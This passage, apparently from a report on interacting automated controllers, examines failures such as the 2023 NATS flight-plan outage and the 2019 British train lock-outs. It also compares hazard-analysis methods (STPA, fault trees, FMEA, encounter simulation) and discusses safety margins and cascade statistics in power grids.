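Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, while the software handled about 800 an hour at busy times. The controllers' system held four hours of stored data, which went out of date as flights changed. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00, 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00. It lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost £75 million to £100 million. Aviation News Online's *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* breaks the passengers down into about 300,000 with cancelled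 flights, 95,000 delayed by more than three hours and 300,000 with shorter delays.

Engineers also had difficulty restarting the software. Another computer sent it flight plans and kept each one at the front of the queue until it received confirmation that the plan had been processed. Each time engineers restored the connection, this computer resent the Los Angeles plan and the software stopped again. The engineer who could perform a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS did not ask the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for help until more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

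The software was designed to stop when a route made no sense, and it did. But NATS's design document also required it to handle duplicate waypoint names, and the programmers had left out that logic, so the software itself was faulty. The review describes no broken safety rule and no safety incident resulting from the failure.

NATS defended the shutdown by saying that the program could not distinguish one faulty plan from many. That is a reason to stop and raise an alarm, but a weak reason to give the same plan to the backup. Frequentis Comsoft agreed in hindsight that the design should have prevented this, and the review panel thought the system should have been able to set the plan aside. An independently written second program might also have helped, but it would have been expensive to develop and test. NATS uses different software in its most safety-critical backups, such as those for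 radar and radio, but neither company knew of an air traffic organisation that did so for flight plans.

### Trains that needed a technician, 9 August 2019

The third condition, a quick restart, matters most when many machines stop together. At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The line's relays cleared the short circuit normally, but an offshore wind farm, part of a gas power station and many small generators stopped supplying power. The *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, puts the early loss at about 1,500 megawatts. The grid operator, National Grid ESO, held enough reserve to replace 1,000 megawatts, the largest single loss it expected, according to its *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019).

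Some of the small generators made matters worse by disconnecting because the frequency was falling quickly. After a further loss at the gas station, the frequency fell below 48.8 hertz, and automatic load shedding cut off 1.15 million customers. The frequency was back at 50 hertz within five minutes of the lightning strike, and all customers had power again within 45 minutes.

The railway took much longer to recover, although most trains still had power. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) found that 29 trains shut down within a fifth of a second of the frequency dropping below 49 hertz. It stayed there for only about 33 seconds. Drivers managed to restart seven of the trains, but the other 22 needed a technician with a laptop. The operator, Govia Thameslink Railway, had 18 technicians to send at first, and some trains were hard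 to reach. Across the network, train companies cancelled 371 services and cut short another 220. (The operator's own count was higher, at 60 trains shut down, according to RAIL's *Software prevented GTR Desiro City's from being reset*.)

The trains that drivers could restart had the older software. Siemens, the manufacturer, had noticed that a driver could clear a shutdown without knowing that a dangerous electrical fault had caused it. In the new version, certain faults therefore led to a permanent lock-out that only a technician could clear. This was a sensible precaution against fire or electrocution, but Siemens had also made low supply frequency a trigger.

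A train disconnects at low frequency because its power equipment might otherwise interfere with signals. That danger ends when the frequency recovers, so restarting the equipment should not have needed a technician. In the original design, it restarted by itself once the frequency rose above 49.5 hertz. The data centres in Virginia that stayed on backup power for hours had a similar problem.

The trains' software ran as programmed, but the program did not do what its designers intended. The regulator concluded that the fleet's collective response was not "an explicit intention", and Siemens accepted that a brief fall in frequency should not cause a permanent lock-out. The regulator found no breach of the railway rules. The relevant standard allows the supply frequency to fall as low as 47 hertz, but under a note to it, trains may disconnect outside the range of 49 to 51 hertz. The shutdown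 may have helped the grid slightly by reducing demand, but the railway needed the trains to restart as soon as the frequency recovered.

Most faults that cause a permanent lock-out occur inside one train, so a small team of technicians can deal with them, but a fall in supply frequency affects every train on that supply at once. The regulator called for a software change so that low frequency would no longer cause a permanent lock-out, and for Siemens to check whether each of the other triggers was appropriate. Checking which triggers could affect the whole fleet at once would have identified supply frequency before any train stopped.

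## How interactions are analysed before an accident

An engineer who read the trains' specification could have seen that low supply frequency would lock out the whole fleet. A danger that arises between two different devices is harder to find, because neither specification mentions the other device. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device would have passed any test in a car park, but on a ferry the cars moved with their engines off, so the device disabled them and tow trucks had to pull them ashore.

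### Why testing parts and pairs is not enough

The recloser and the dip counters in Virginia would have passed such tests too, since all of them followed their settings in July 2024.

Engineers could test controllers two at a time, but n controllers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each of the roughly 60 connection points that lost load that day had one counter, those counters and one recloser would form about 1,830 pairs.

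Even testing every pair can miss a problem. On the water tank, each controller subtracts 0.8 times the error. Two together subtract 1.6 times the error, which is below the limit of 2, so every pair passes. Three subtract 2.4 times the error, and the water swings further from its target at every step. Ten controllers have 45 pairs but 1,013 combinations of two or more. They can also act in more than 3.6 million different orders, and the delays between actions can vary too. Engineers can't test every case, so they need a way to choose which combinations to examine.

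### Starting from something that breaks

The two most common methods start from failures. One is fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*). The analyst puts an unwanted event at the top and works down through its causes, joining them with AND or OR. For example, a data centre loses power if the grid supply fails AND either the batteries fail OR the diesel engine does not start. If the grid fails once a year, and the batteries fail in 1 per cent of those outages and the engine in 2 per cent, the site loses power about once every 34 years.

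Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. The analyst lists the ways in which each part can fail and what would follow. For the two devices in Virginia, part of the table might look like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recloser | Does not reconnect the line after a temporary short circuit | An undamaged line stays out of service |
| Recloser | Keeps trying after its last permitted attempt | More dips and possible damage |
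| Dip counter | Misses a dip | The site stays on an unreliable supply |
| Dip counter | Counts a dip that did not happen | The site leaves the grid for no reason |

None of these failures occurred in 2024. An analyst can add normal events, such as a recloser's planned attempts, to a fault tree, but has to think of the combination first.

Both methods analyse the parts of a system separately and then combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this is valid only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together, feedback loops don't affect them, and their interactions can be studied two at a time. The three controllers on the tank meet none of these conditions.

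### STPA, applied to a recloser and a dip counter

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find ways an accident could happen without anything failing. The analyst looks for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, whether or not anything is broken. A simplified analysis of the Virginia devices can illustrate the method's four steps.

The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent, such as a blackout or an interruption to computing, and then derives the hazards from them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard here is that the grid loses more demand at once than it can balance. Another is that the computers lose their power supply.

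The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The utility sets the recloser, which opens and closes a line and measures the line's current and voltage. The data centre's owner sets the counter, which moves the site on and off the grid and measures the voltage there. The recloser's actions change the voltage that the counter measures, but the diagram has no arrow showing the reclosing schedule going to the data centre or the counter's setting going to the utility. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose such gaps.

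In the third step, the analyst considers four ways in which each command could be unsafe.

| Type of unsafe command | Recloser: reconnect the line | Counter: move the site to backup power |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Leaves an undamaged line out when other lines are heavily loaded | Leaves the site on a supply that is about to fail |
| Given | Reconnects a line with a permanent short circuit when nearby counters are one dip from their limit | Moves the site when the dips come from one faulty line and the grid is otherwise sound |
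| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Makes its attempts so close together that they fall within one counting period | Acts at the same moment as dozens of other sites |
| Stopped too soon or lasting too long | Does not apply to a single command | Keeps the site off the grid for hours after the voltage recovers |

The fourth step is to write causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about. A controller acts on its built-in picture of the world, which STPA calls its process model. In the counter's process model, three dips in a minute mean a failing supply. That is wrong when a recloser is testing one line, and the counter receives no signal that would correct it. The sites act together because they copied one design. The analyst also considers sensible commands that are not carried out, as when staff try to return the load but a switch sticks on backup power.

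The analyst can then turn the unsafe commands into constraints. Let R be the largest number of dips that reclosing can cause within the counter's time window, and N the number of dips at which the counter acts. The two devices are compatible only if R is less than N. In July 2024 no 60-second period contained more than four dips, so R was 4, while N was typically 3. Suitable constraints would be:

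- The recloser must not cause more than four dips in any 60 seconds.
- The counter must not move its site to backup power for four dips or fewer in 60 seconds, and must allow the load to return once the voltage has been normal for an agreed time.

The recloser already met its constraint in 2024, but writing the constraint down would prevent the utility from adding a reclosing attempt without checking what the counters tolerate. If lightning permanently damaged two nearby lines at about the same time, their reclosers could cause eight dips in a minute, or twelve in 82 seconds. PJM's draft rule would not cover that, because it lets a site keep a counter if the site can tolerate six dips in 90 seconds.

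This analysis is easy after the event, but in 2023 a utility's analyst would probably have left the counter off the diagram. Even the investigators learned about it only by telephoning the industry. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system's boundary around the parts that its designers have some control over. A utility's analysis would then exclude the inside of a data centre, and a data centre's would exclude the recloser. STPA would have helped most if someone with authority over both, such as a grid operator or regulator, had commissioned it.

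STPA also does not estimate size or likelihood. It would produce the same table for one 25-megawatt site, which hardly matters to the grid, as for sixty such sites.

### Does STPA find more than the older methods?

Leveson (2003) reported an early comparison in which STPA was more complete than a fault tree analysis. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas say that in every evaluation STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They add that in some cases only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. These are strong claims from the method's inventor and a close colleague, and the handbook gives no figures for them.

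Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven and set them three tasks: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and TCAS. Each group used a different method on each task, and every method was applied once to every system. The groups had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each task, and wrote safety requirements for the software.

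| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took about a third longer than fault trees, which does not fit the handbook's claim about cost. But it also produced more per hour of work, with 23 per cent of the listed requirements, compared with 21 for FMEA and 16 for fault trees. The STPA groups may have had more to add, since they used nearly all of the two hours.

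The first column adds up to exactly 100 per cent, which suggests that a requirement was counted twice if two methods produced it, so the column mostly measures how long each list was. It does not show how many dangers all three methods missed, or how many of the listed requirements would have prevented an accident. Each group wrote one joint list, so the sample is only three lists for each method. The researchers also had an interest in STPA, as a developer of software for it helped them try out the experiment. The wider range of requirement types is the more persuasive result, because a long list of similar items would not produce it.

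Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe how Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with aviation's standard assessment process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, particularly ones involving software and people.

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) warns that analysts with different perspectives draw different control structures, and that these differences significantly affect the results. It suggests standard steps for drawing a control structure, but does not test whether separate analysts would then agree. Leveson and Thomas are less worried, because an analyst who mistakes a command for feedback should still find the problem in the next step. However, their argument does not cover a controller that is missing from the control structure.

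### Millions of simulated encounters

Aviation engineers can measure how two controllers interact, as well as describe it, by simulating near mid-air collisions. These are usually defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Real collisions are too rare to rely on, because jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, according to Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. At more than 75 million flight hours a year, that is one every eight or nine years.

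They first build a statistical model of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes one based on nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States. A computer draws encounters from the model and runs each one twice, once without a collision-avoidance system and once with it. The risk ratio compares the results:

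risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system / probability without it

A ratio of 0.1 means that the system removes nine-tenths of the risk. Dangerous encounters are rare, so engineers simulate more of them than real traffic would produce and give each less weight. If a type of encounter is 100 times as common in the simulation as in the sky, each one counts as one-hundredth of an encounter.

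A system meant to prevent near-collisions can also cause them. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), a study of pilots avoiding each other by eye, therefore counts unresolved near-collisions separately from induced ones. An unresolved near-collision happens with or without the avoidance manoeuvre, while an induced one happens only because of it. The figures below are invented.

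| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions without the system | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Unresolved | 200 | 160 |
| Induced | 40 | 80 |
| Risk ratio | 240 / 2,000 = 0.12 | 240 / 2,000 = 0.12 |

Systems A and B have the same risk ratio, but B causes twice as many near-collisions. Überlingen was an induced collision in this sense, because the Tupolev would have passed below the Boeing if TCAS had not told the Boeing's crew to descend.

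Katz and colleagues report that TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about eight, to a risk ratio of about 0.125, when only one of the aircraft has it. ICAO's target ratio is 0.18 for that case, 0.04 when both aircraft have TCAS and both crews respond, and 0.32 when both have it but only one crew responds. ICAO therefore accepts a higher risk when the other crew ignores TCAS than when the other aircraft lacks it, probably because the two units have already coordinated directions that only one crew will follow.

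To choose an advisory, TCAS projects a standard climb and a standard descent and selects the direction that gives more vertical distance from the other aircraft. It then selects the mildest instruction that gives enough distance. Both steps allow five seconds for the pilot to respond. Engineers wrote this logic as a large set of if-then rules, and Katz and colleagues say that changing even one can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict.

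The successor, ACAS X, replaces most of those rules with a calculation. Engineers estimate how likely the aircraft are to move in different ways, and assign a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to each alert. If the penalty is 10,000 points for a near-collision and 1 point for an alert, an alert is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than 1 in 10,000. A computer works backwards from the point where the aircraft are closest to find the advisory with the lowest expected penalty in every situation.

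*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) compares ACAS X with TCAS version 7.1 on three sets of 75.2 million, 5.96 million and 100,000 simulated encounters. Near-collisions were 17 to 54 per cent less probable with ACAS X than with TCAS. Random sampling rarely produces the near-collisions that remain, so the paper also presents a learning program that steers the simulation towards them while keeping the events as probable as it can. This gives engineers realistic failures to study.

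Simulations of this kind depend on the behaviour that engineers put into them. If every simulated pilot obeys an advisory after five seconds, the simulation cannot reproduce the Überlingen collision. The radar data reflect air traffic controllers' usual instructions, but a simulation based on those data has no simulated air traffic controller who can issue a new instruction after an advisory begins. Most encounters also involve only two aircraft, so they leave out the problem of the third controller on the tank.

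### Grid studies and other people's equipment

One of the two main kinds of study grid engineers use is the relay coordination study, which checks that the relay nearest a short circuit acts first. Engineers calculate the current and voltage at each relay for short circuits in many places, then compare the relays' response times. If the nearest relay takes 0.3 seconds, its breaker needs 0.1 seconds to open and the engineers want a margin of 0.2 seconds, the backup relay must wait at least 0.6 seconds. To study relays near the edge of its network, a utility also needs its neighbour's relay settings.

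A relay coordination study assumes a short circuit, but the Sammis–Star line had none when it tripped in 2003. Relays that are perfectly coordinated with one another can still disconnect a line that is only overloaded. Engineers therefore have to check separately how relays respond to heavy load, as the relay loadability standard now requires.

A dynamic simulation of a power grid represents each generator, voltage controller and large load as a set of equations, applies a disturbance, and calculates the response in steps of a few milliseconds. Because all the controllers act on the same simulated grid, the simulation can reveal an interaction that nobody had suspected, but only if the models are accurate. After the western North American grid broke up in a blackout on 10 August 1996, engineers entered the day's events into their standard model, and the simulated grid stayed stable. They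 had to correct several component models before they could reproduce the growing power swings that had caused the collapse.

Some errors come from the type of simulation. Programs that cover a whole region usually treat the voltage as a smooth wave to save computing time. The solar inverters disconnected during the Blue Cut fire because a short circuit had distorted the wave, so this kind of program would not have shown the problem. More detailed simulations can show it, but they run far more slowly and require the manufacturer's control code, which many companies regard as a trade secret.

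Omitting one detail from a model of data centres can greatly change the result. A planner who modelled Virginia's data centres as ordinary demand would have expected almost all of that demand to stay on the grid in July 2024. A model that included their batteries would have shown the demand leaving and returning within seconds. Only a model that also included the dip counters could have shown 1,260 megawatts leaving for hours.

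NERC's *Incident Review* recommends that utilities require such models before connecting large customers, and that they study how much demand a single short circuit could remove. It found that sites respond in many different ways, some set by equipment suppliers and others by the owners. Bauer told the Texas task force that planners needed to know exactly how every facility would respond. The owners may not notice when a model is wrong. As Power Magazine points out, a data centre's event log does not show the trouble that a disconnection causes on the grid as a problem.

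### What trading firms have to test

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires each firm to test its own new or substantially changed trading algorithms before using them. The firm must show that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it still works in a stressed market. It must run the tests away from the live market, in its own test environment or one supplied by an exchange or vendor. It must also set limits beforehand on the size and number of orders, the positions the algorithm can build up and the number of markets it can use.

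Exchanges have a matching duty under *Capacity and Resilience of Trading Venues*, a chapter of the companion regulation. They must require members to certify that they have tested their algorithms and to explain how they did so. They must also offer either a simulation that is as realistic as possible, including disorderly conditions, or imaginary securities for test trades.

These tests mostly examine how an algorithm responds to the market rather than how other firms respond to the algorithm. A recital to the rules, in the version published by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, calls for tests of how an algorithm responds when trading threatens to become disorderly. In the simple model of the 2010 selling program, resales by other traders cut the time needed to complete the order from 76 minutes to 13. A firm that tested the program on a recorded day of trading would see only the slower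 sale, because the traders in a recording do not respond to new orders.

In a consultation, the European regulator ESMA suggested guidance that would focus tests on how an algorithm interacts with the market and whether it amplifies price movements. ESMA (2021) reports that a slight majority of respondents considered existing procedures good enough, though most wanted better test environments. Some said that the exchanges' environments suited only connection checks, simple algorithms and some stress tests, and could rarely reproduce a complex market. Others said that a realistic test often needs several exchanges and data sources at once. ESMA then proposed broad principles, such as that an algorithm should not add to excess volatility, and would leave firms to decide how to test for it.

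ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) clarifies when a firm should test again. Retraining a machine-learning component can count as a material change, and so can a series of small adjustments that add up. The briefing also covers changes to data feeds and trading systems. Its list of examples does not include a rival's new algorithm, although that could alter the effect of a firm's unchanged algorithm. The required stress test also covers a single firm, checking whether its systems can cope with twice the highest volume of the past six months.

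American trading rules rely more on limits than on tests. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or appear to be mistakes. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, recommended testing algorithms before use in guidance it issued in 2015. The CFTC, which regulates futures markets, proposed detailed testing requirements in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020 and adopted principles that leave most of the detail to exchanges.

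Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, comes closest to requiring a joint test. Exchanges must test their backup systems with important trading firms at least once a year and coordinate these tests across the industry. But the tests check whether firms can still connect and trade after a disaster. None of these European or American rules requires several firms to run their algorithms against one another.

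### What each field can find in advance

| Method | Other controllers included | Can find | Can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Any that the analyst draws | Conflicting commands and missing information | Controllers left off the diagram, and the size of the effect |
| Encounter simulation | Usually one other aircraft and its pilot | Advisories that cause near-collisions | Behaviour absent from the pilot model |
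| Relay coordination study | Nearby relays | Relays that act in the wrong order | Trips caused by load alone |
| Dynamic grid simulation | All equipment with a model | Cascades and growing oscillations | Undisclosed settings |
| Tests of trading algorithms | Usually recorded or simulated traders | Programming errors and poor responses to stress | Live responses from other firms |

Interactions between controllers are easiest to analyse in aviation, because every TCAS unit follows a published standard that changes about once a decade, an encounter lasts about a minute, and aircraft can turn or climb only so fast. Grid equipment also obeys physical laws, but thousands of owners choose its settings. Trading firms keep their programs secret, change them often and try to profit from one another's habits, so a joint test could be out of date within weeks.

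The methods are more useful together. STPA could have led analysts to examine the number of dips in a minute, and a dynamic simulation could then have estimated how many megawatts depended on it. Some respondents to ESMA's consultation asked for open testing sessions and for simulated markets with enough orders to trade against. If several firms joined the same session, it could show whether their programs sell in response to one another's sales, but not how they behave with real money at stake. No firm would have to reveal its code.

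## How much safety margin is enough

None of these methods will find every dangerous interaction, so engineers also rely on safety margins. A safety margin is the distance between normal operation and the point where equipment trips, breaks or collides. Margins are expensive because a line or generator kept free for emergencies earns little the rest of the time. Grid engineers size most margins so that the grid keeps running after the loss of any one part.

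### One loss at a time

Under the N-1 rule, a grid must withstand the loss of any one major line, transformer or generator. Engineers simulate each loss in turn and check that the remaining equipment can carry the load and that voltages stay within limits. After a real loss, operators have to adjust the grid until it could survive another. In 2003, NERC's policies allowed them up to 30 minutes to do this. FirstEnergy lost its second large line 26 minutes after the first, and its third less than ten minutes after that.

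With n equal lines, the rule leaves 1/n of the total capacity free, which is a third with three lines but a tenth with ten. Surviving any two losses would double the idle share. It would also require far more studies, since a network of 614 lines has 614 possible single losses but 188,191 possible pairs. Planners study pairs that one event could plausibly remove, such as two circuits on the same towers. For other pairs, they count on having time to deal with the first loss before the second.

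NERC's *BAL-002-2 Reliability Standard* requires the organisations that balance electricity supply and demand to hold a reserve at least as large as their "most severe single contingency", the largest loss of supply that one event could cause. If that is the loss of a 1,200-megawatt nuclear unit, they need at least 1,200 megawatts in reserve. In western North America they may need more, because NERC's *WECC Standard BAL-002-WECC-2* sets the minimum at the largest single loss or at 3 per cent of demand plus 3 per cent of generation, whichever is greater. A region with the same nuclear unit, 30,000 megawatts of demand and 28,000 of generation would need 1,740 megawatts.

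Neighbouring utilities can also pool their reserves. Three utilities that each have a 1,000-megawatt unit need a total of 3,000 megawatts of reserve if each covers its own unit, but only 1,000 if they share, as long as they don't lose two units at once.

Reserves have to act quickly too. Since 1996, a region that suffers a large loss has had 15 minutes to correct its area control error, which is roughly the gap between the power it should supply and the power it does. The previous limit was ten minutes, according to NERC's *BAL-002-2 Background Document* (2015). A later draft of that document states that the standard does not cover losses above the largest single one, though these "do occur". NERC argued that a fixed deadline was too simple for events with so many interactions, and left these larger losses to its other standards. When FERC approved the standard, it told NERC to study their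 risks.

### When a hundred devices act as one

Sizing a reserve to the largest single loss works well if devices fail independently. Suppose n devices each trip on a given day with probability p. On average np of them trip, whether or not they influence one another. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is

np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)c)

where c is the correlation between any two devices. It is 0 if they trip independently and 1 if they always do the same thing. The part without c adds up the variances of the individual devices. The rest comes from the pairs, and because there are so many pairs, even a small correlation matters when n is large.

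If each of 100 devices has a 1 per cent chance of tripping on a given day, an average of one trips per day. The standard deviation of that daily count is about 1 when the correlation between any two devices, c, is 0, and about 7 when c is 0.5.

The chance of losing all 100 devices at once depends on how they are linked. In the simplest model, they all follow one shared signal with probability c and otherwise act independently. If each device trips with probability p, the chance that all 100 trip together is about c times p.

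| Correlation | Average number tripped | Standard deviation | Chance that all 100 trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | practically zero |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7.1 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1 | 9.9 | 1 in 100 |

A reserve that covers nine devices would fall short about once in 13 million days if the devices were independent, but about once in 200 days at a correlation of 0.5.

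In July 2024, one short circuit in Virginia removed 1,500 megawatts of demand because many data centres shared a setting. A planner who studied the loss of each data centre separately, or of the faulty line, would have found nothing serious. In Britain in August 2019, a reserve of 1,000 megawatts was too small partly because many small generators had responded to the same disturbance.

Planners can adapt the N-1 rule by counting events instead of equipment, so that the largest single loss includes everything one short circuit could disconnect. They then need to know the devices' settings. Past records may not help, because a hundred devices with the same untested setting will look independent until an event triggers it.

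### How far one failure spreads

The correlation formula suits devices that trip together. For a cascade, in which one trip causes the next, engineers often use a branching model. Each failure causes m more on average, so one initial failure leads to m failures in the next generation, m² in the one after that, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

which is 2 failures at m = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the cascade may continue until it runs out of equipment.

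Most cascades are much shorter than the average. Suppose the number of further failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for rare independent events. At m = 0.9, more than half of all cascades stop after one or two failures, and a few very long ones raise the average to ten. Operators could therefore see a long run of harmless incidents on a grid that was close to the limit.

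The value of m depends on the margins. In a hypothetical large network, each line that trips adds 1 megawatt to 100 others, whose spare capacities are spread evenly between zero and 200 megawatts. Each of those lines has a 1-in-200 chance of having less than 1 megawatt to spare, so m is 100/200, or 0.5, and the expected total is two failures. If rising demand cuts the top of the range to 111 megawatts, m rises to 0.9 and the total to ten. A further cut of 10 megawatts brings the total to about 100, so each megawatt of margin prevents more failures as margins shrink.

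*Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) uses 14 years of records from a North American utility to measure how real outages spread. It groups outages less than an hour apart into one cascade and, within each cascade, outages no more than a minute apart into one generation. The 10,942 automatic outages formed 6,687 cascades, 84 per cent of which had only one generation.

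If an earlier outage had caused every outage after the first in each cascade, m would have been about 0.39. Some cascades began with several outages at once, so the true figure must be lower. On average, this grid was well below the critical value of 1.

But m is not constant. Using the same records, Dobson (2018) found in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* that a cascade becomes more likely to continue the longer it has lasted. The number of generations fits a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of exactly k generations is proportional to 1/kˢ, with s close to 3. That implies the following chances.

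| Generation reached | Chance of another |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 9 | 80% |

Over all generations in the records, the chance that another would follow was about 27 per cent. If that chance had stayed constant, only about one cascade in 150,000 would have reached ten generations. The fitted distribution gives about one in 200. A planner who used the average would therefore badly underestimate how often the long cascades that cause blackouts occur.

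Cascades also spread further in bad weather. Dobson estimates that 3.7 per cent of those that start in storms reach ten generations, compared with 0.4 per cent of the rest. Estimating such figures well takes about 1,000 cascades, which at this utility's rate means about two years of records. (Dobson's figure of 1.3 years seems to count single outages instead of cascades.)

These figures are based on the timing of outages, which can't prove that one caused another. The utility had a new cascade every 18 hours on average, so about 5 per cent would have been followed by an unrelated outage within an hour. That could account for nearly a third of the cascades that appeared to spread. A storm can also bring down several lines independently, and long cascades may be common in storms because the storm makes every outage more likely from the start. But Dobson found the same type of distribution with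 and without storms, so the weather doesn't explain the whole pattern.

Tracking only one effect of a cascade can also overstate the safety margin. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) analyses line outages, lost demand and isolated substations together, and finds the system closer to the critical point than analysing any one of them alone would indicate.

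Adding capacity around the first fault would not contain most of these cascades. Dobson and colleagues found that 17 per cent of successive steps were to a neighbouring line and 23 per cent were the same line tripping again. The other 60 per cent were to lines further away, and half of all steps covered more than 100 miles of the network.

### Why margins shrink

The owners of a power grid have a reason to use its spare capacity when the grid never seems to need it. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) why organisations tend to drift towards accidents. Managers try to cut costs and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move everyday practice towards the limit of safe operation, in small steps that usually have no bad result.

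Multiple safeguards can hide this drift. When somebody bypasses one of several defences, nothing happens, because the others still work. How close that person is to an accident depends on which defences other people have bypassed, perhaps in another department or company. Rasmussen cites court reports on the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, Chernobyl and the Bhopal chemical disaster, and argues that these accidents came from gradual drift under commercial pressure rather than a coincidence of independent errors.

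Accident reports are weak evidence that organisations generally tend to lose their safety margins, since organisations that kept their margins do not appear in them. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a simulation that reproduces this drift, but its designers built it from Rasmussen's account, so it mainly shows that the account is consistent.

Rasmussen warns that people will probably adapt to a wider safety margin and use it up, and that they may end up less safe if the redesigned system leaves less room to recover. He would rather make the limit visible and let people practise working near it. A visible limit would have helped at the Beck plant in 1965, where the operators did not know their relays' limit.

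Margins can also shrink without any carelessness. In OPA, a family of power grid simulations, lines fail at random each day and may start a cascade. Demand grows by about 2 per cent a year, and after a blackout engineers upgrade the lines that were out or overloaded. *Effects of demand control* (2020) applies the model to an artificial network of 617 lines. *Resilience and performance of the power grid* (2020), which applies it to the Balearic Islands, describes the simulated grid as always operating close to its critical capacity. Upgrades lower the risk only until demand catches up. With demand growing at 2 per cent a year, a line given 10 per cent more capacity is back at its old loading in about five years.

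If real grids behave like this, severe blackouts are a lasting result of how utilities invest. Supporters cite the sizes of real blackouts, which roughly follow a power law, so very large ones are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. But *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) finds too little statistical evidence that real grids organise themselves in this way. It also describes a model in which the power law comes from the uneven distribution of demand, without any drift towards a critical point.

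Other simulations produce either very small blackouts or very large ones, with few in between. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) tries to reconcile the two patterns and finds that the result depends on how much overload a line tolerates and on the rules by which overloaded lines fail. A utility can learn about large blackouts from medium ones, so if medium ones are rare, it may get little warning of a large one.

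Rules can slow the loss of margin. American relays must now tolerate a minimum load that rises with the line's rating, so growing flows cannot use up the margin unnoticed as they did at Beck. Spain's rules, however, removed a margin by letting the grid run at 435 kilovolts, the voltage at which older plants could disconnect.

Aviation regulators have deliberately reduced a safety margin. Aircraft cruising above 29,000 feet used to need 2,000 feet of vertical separation, because altimeters were less accurate at that height. Europe halved the distance in January 2002 and the United States in 2005, which made room for more flights. Regulators first required more accurate altimeters and monitored how well aircraft held their heights. This differs from the drift Rasmussen describes, because regulators knew how large the margin was and checked what would replace it.

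### Can extra safeguards cause accidents?

Backups are another kind of margin, and they are what Perrow and the high-reliability researchers disagree about most. Perrow thinks some complex, tightly coupled systems are so dangerous that society should abandon or redesign them. He also thinks redundant parts and safety devices may make these systems more dangerous, because they add connections that nobody fully understands.

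The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The arsenal was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. But Sagan found a series of near misses, several during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

In October 1962, a sabotage alarm and a test tape, both meant to make the system safer, contributed to two false warnings of attack. On 25 October, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing a fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At an air base in Wisconsin, the alarm wrongly signalled that war had begun, and pilots ran to their aircraft. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators noticed an object near Cuba just as somebody loaded a test tape that simulated a missile attack. The object was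 a satellite, but the staff reported an attack and realised their mistake only when no explosion followed.

Backups can also share a hidden weakness. Several supposedly independent telephone and telegraph routes linked the early-warning command to the bomber command. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, these all ran through one relay station in Colorado. When a motor there overheated, every line failed, and bomber crews across the country started their engines.

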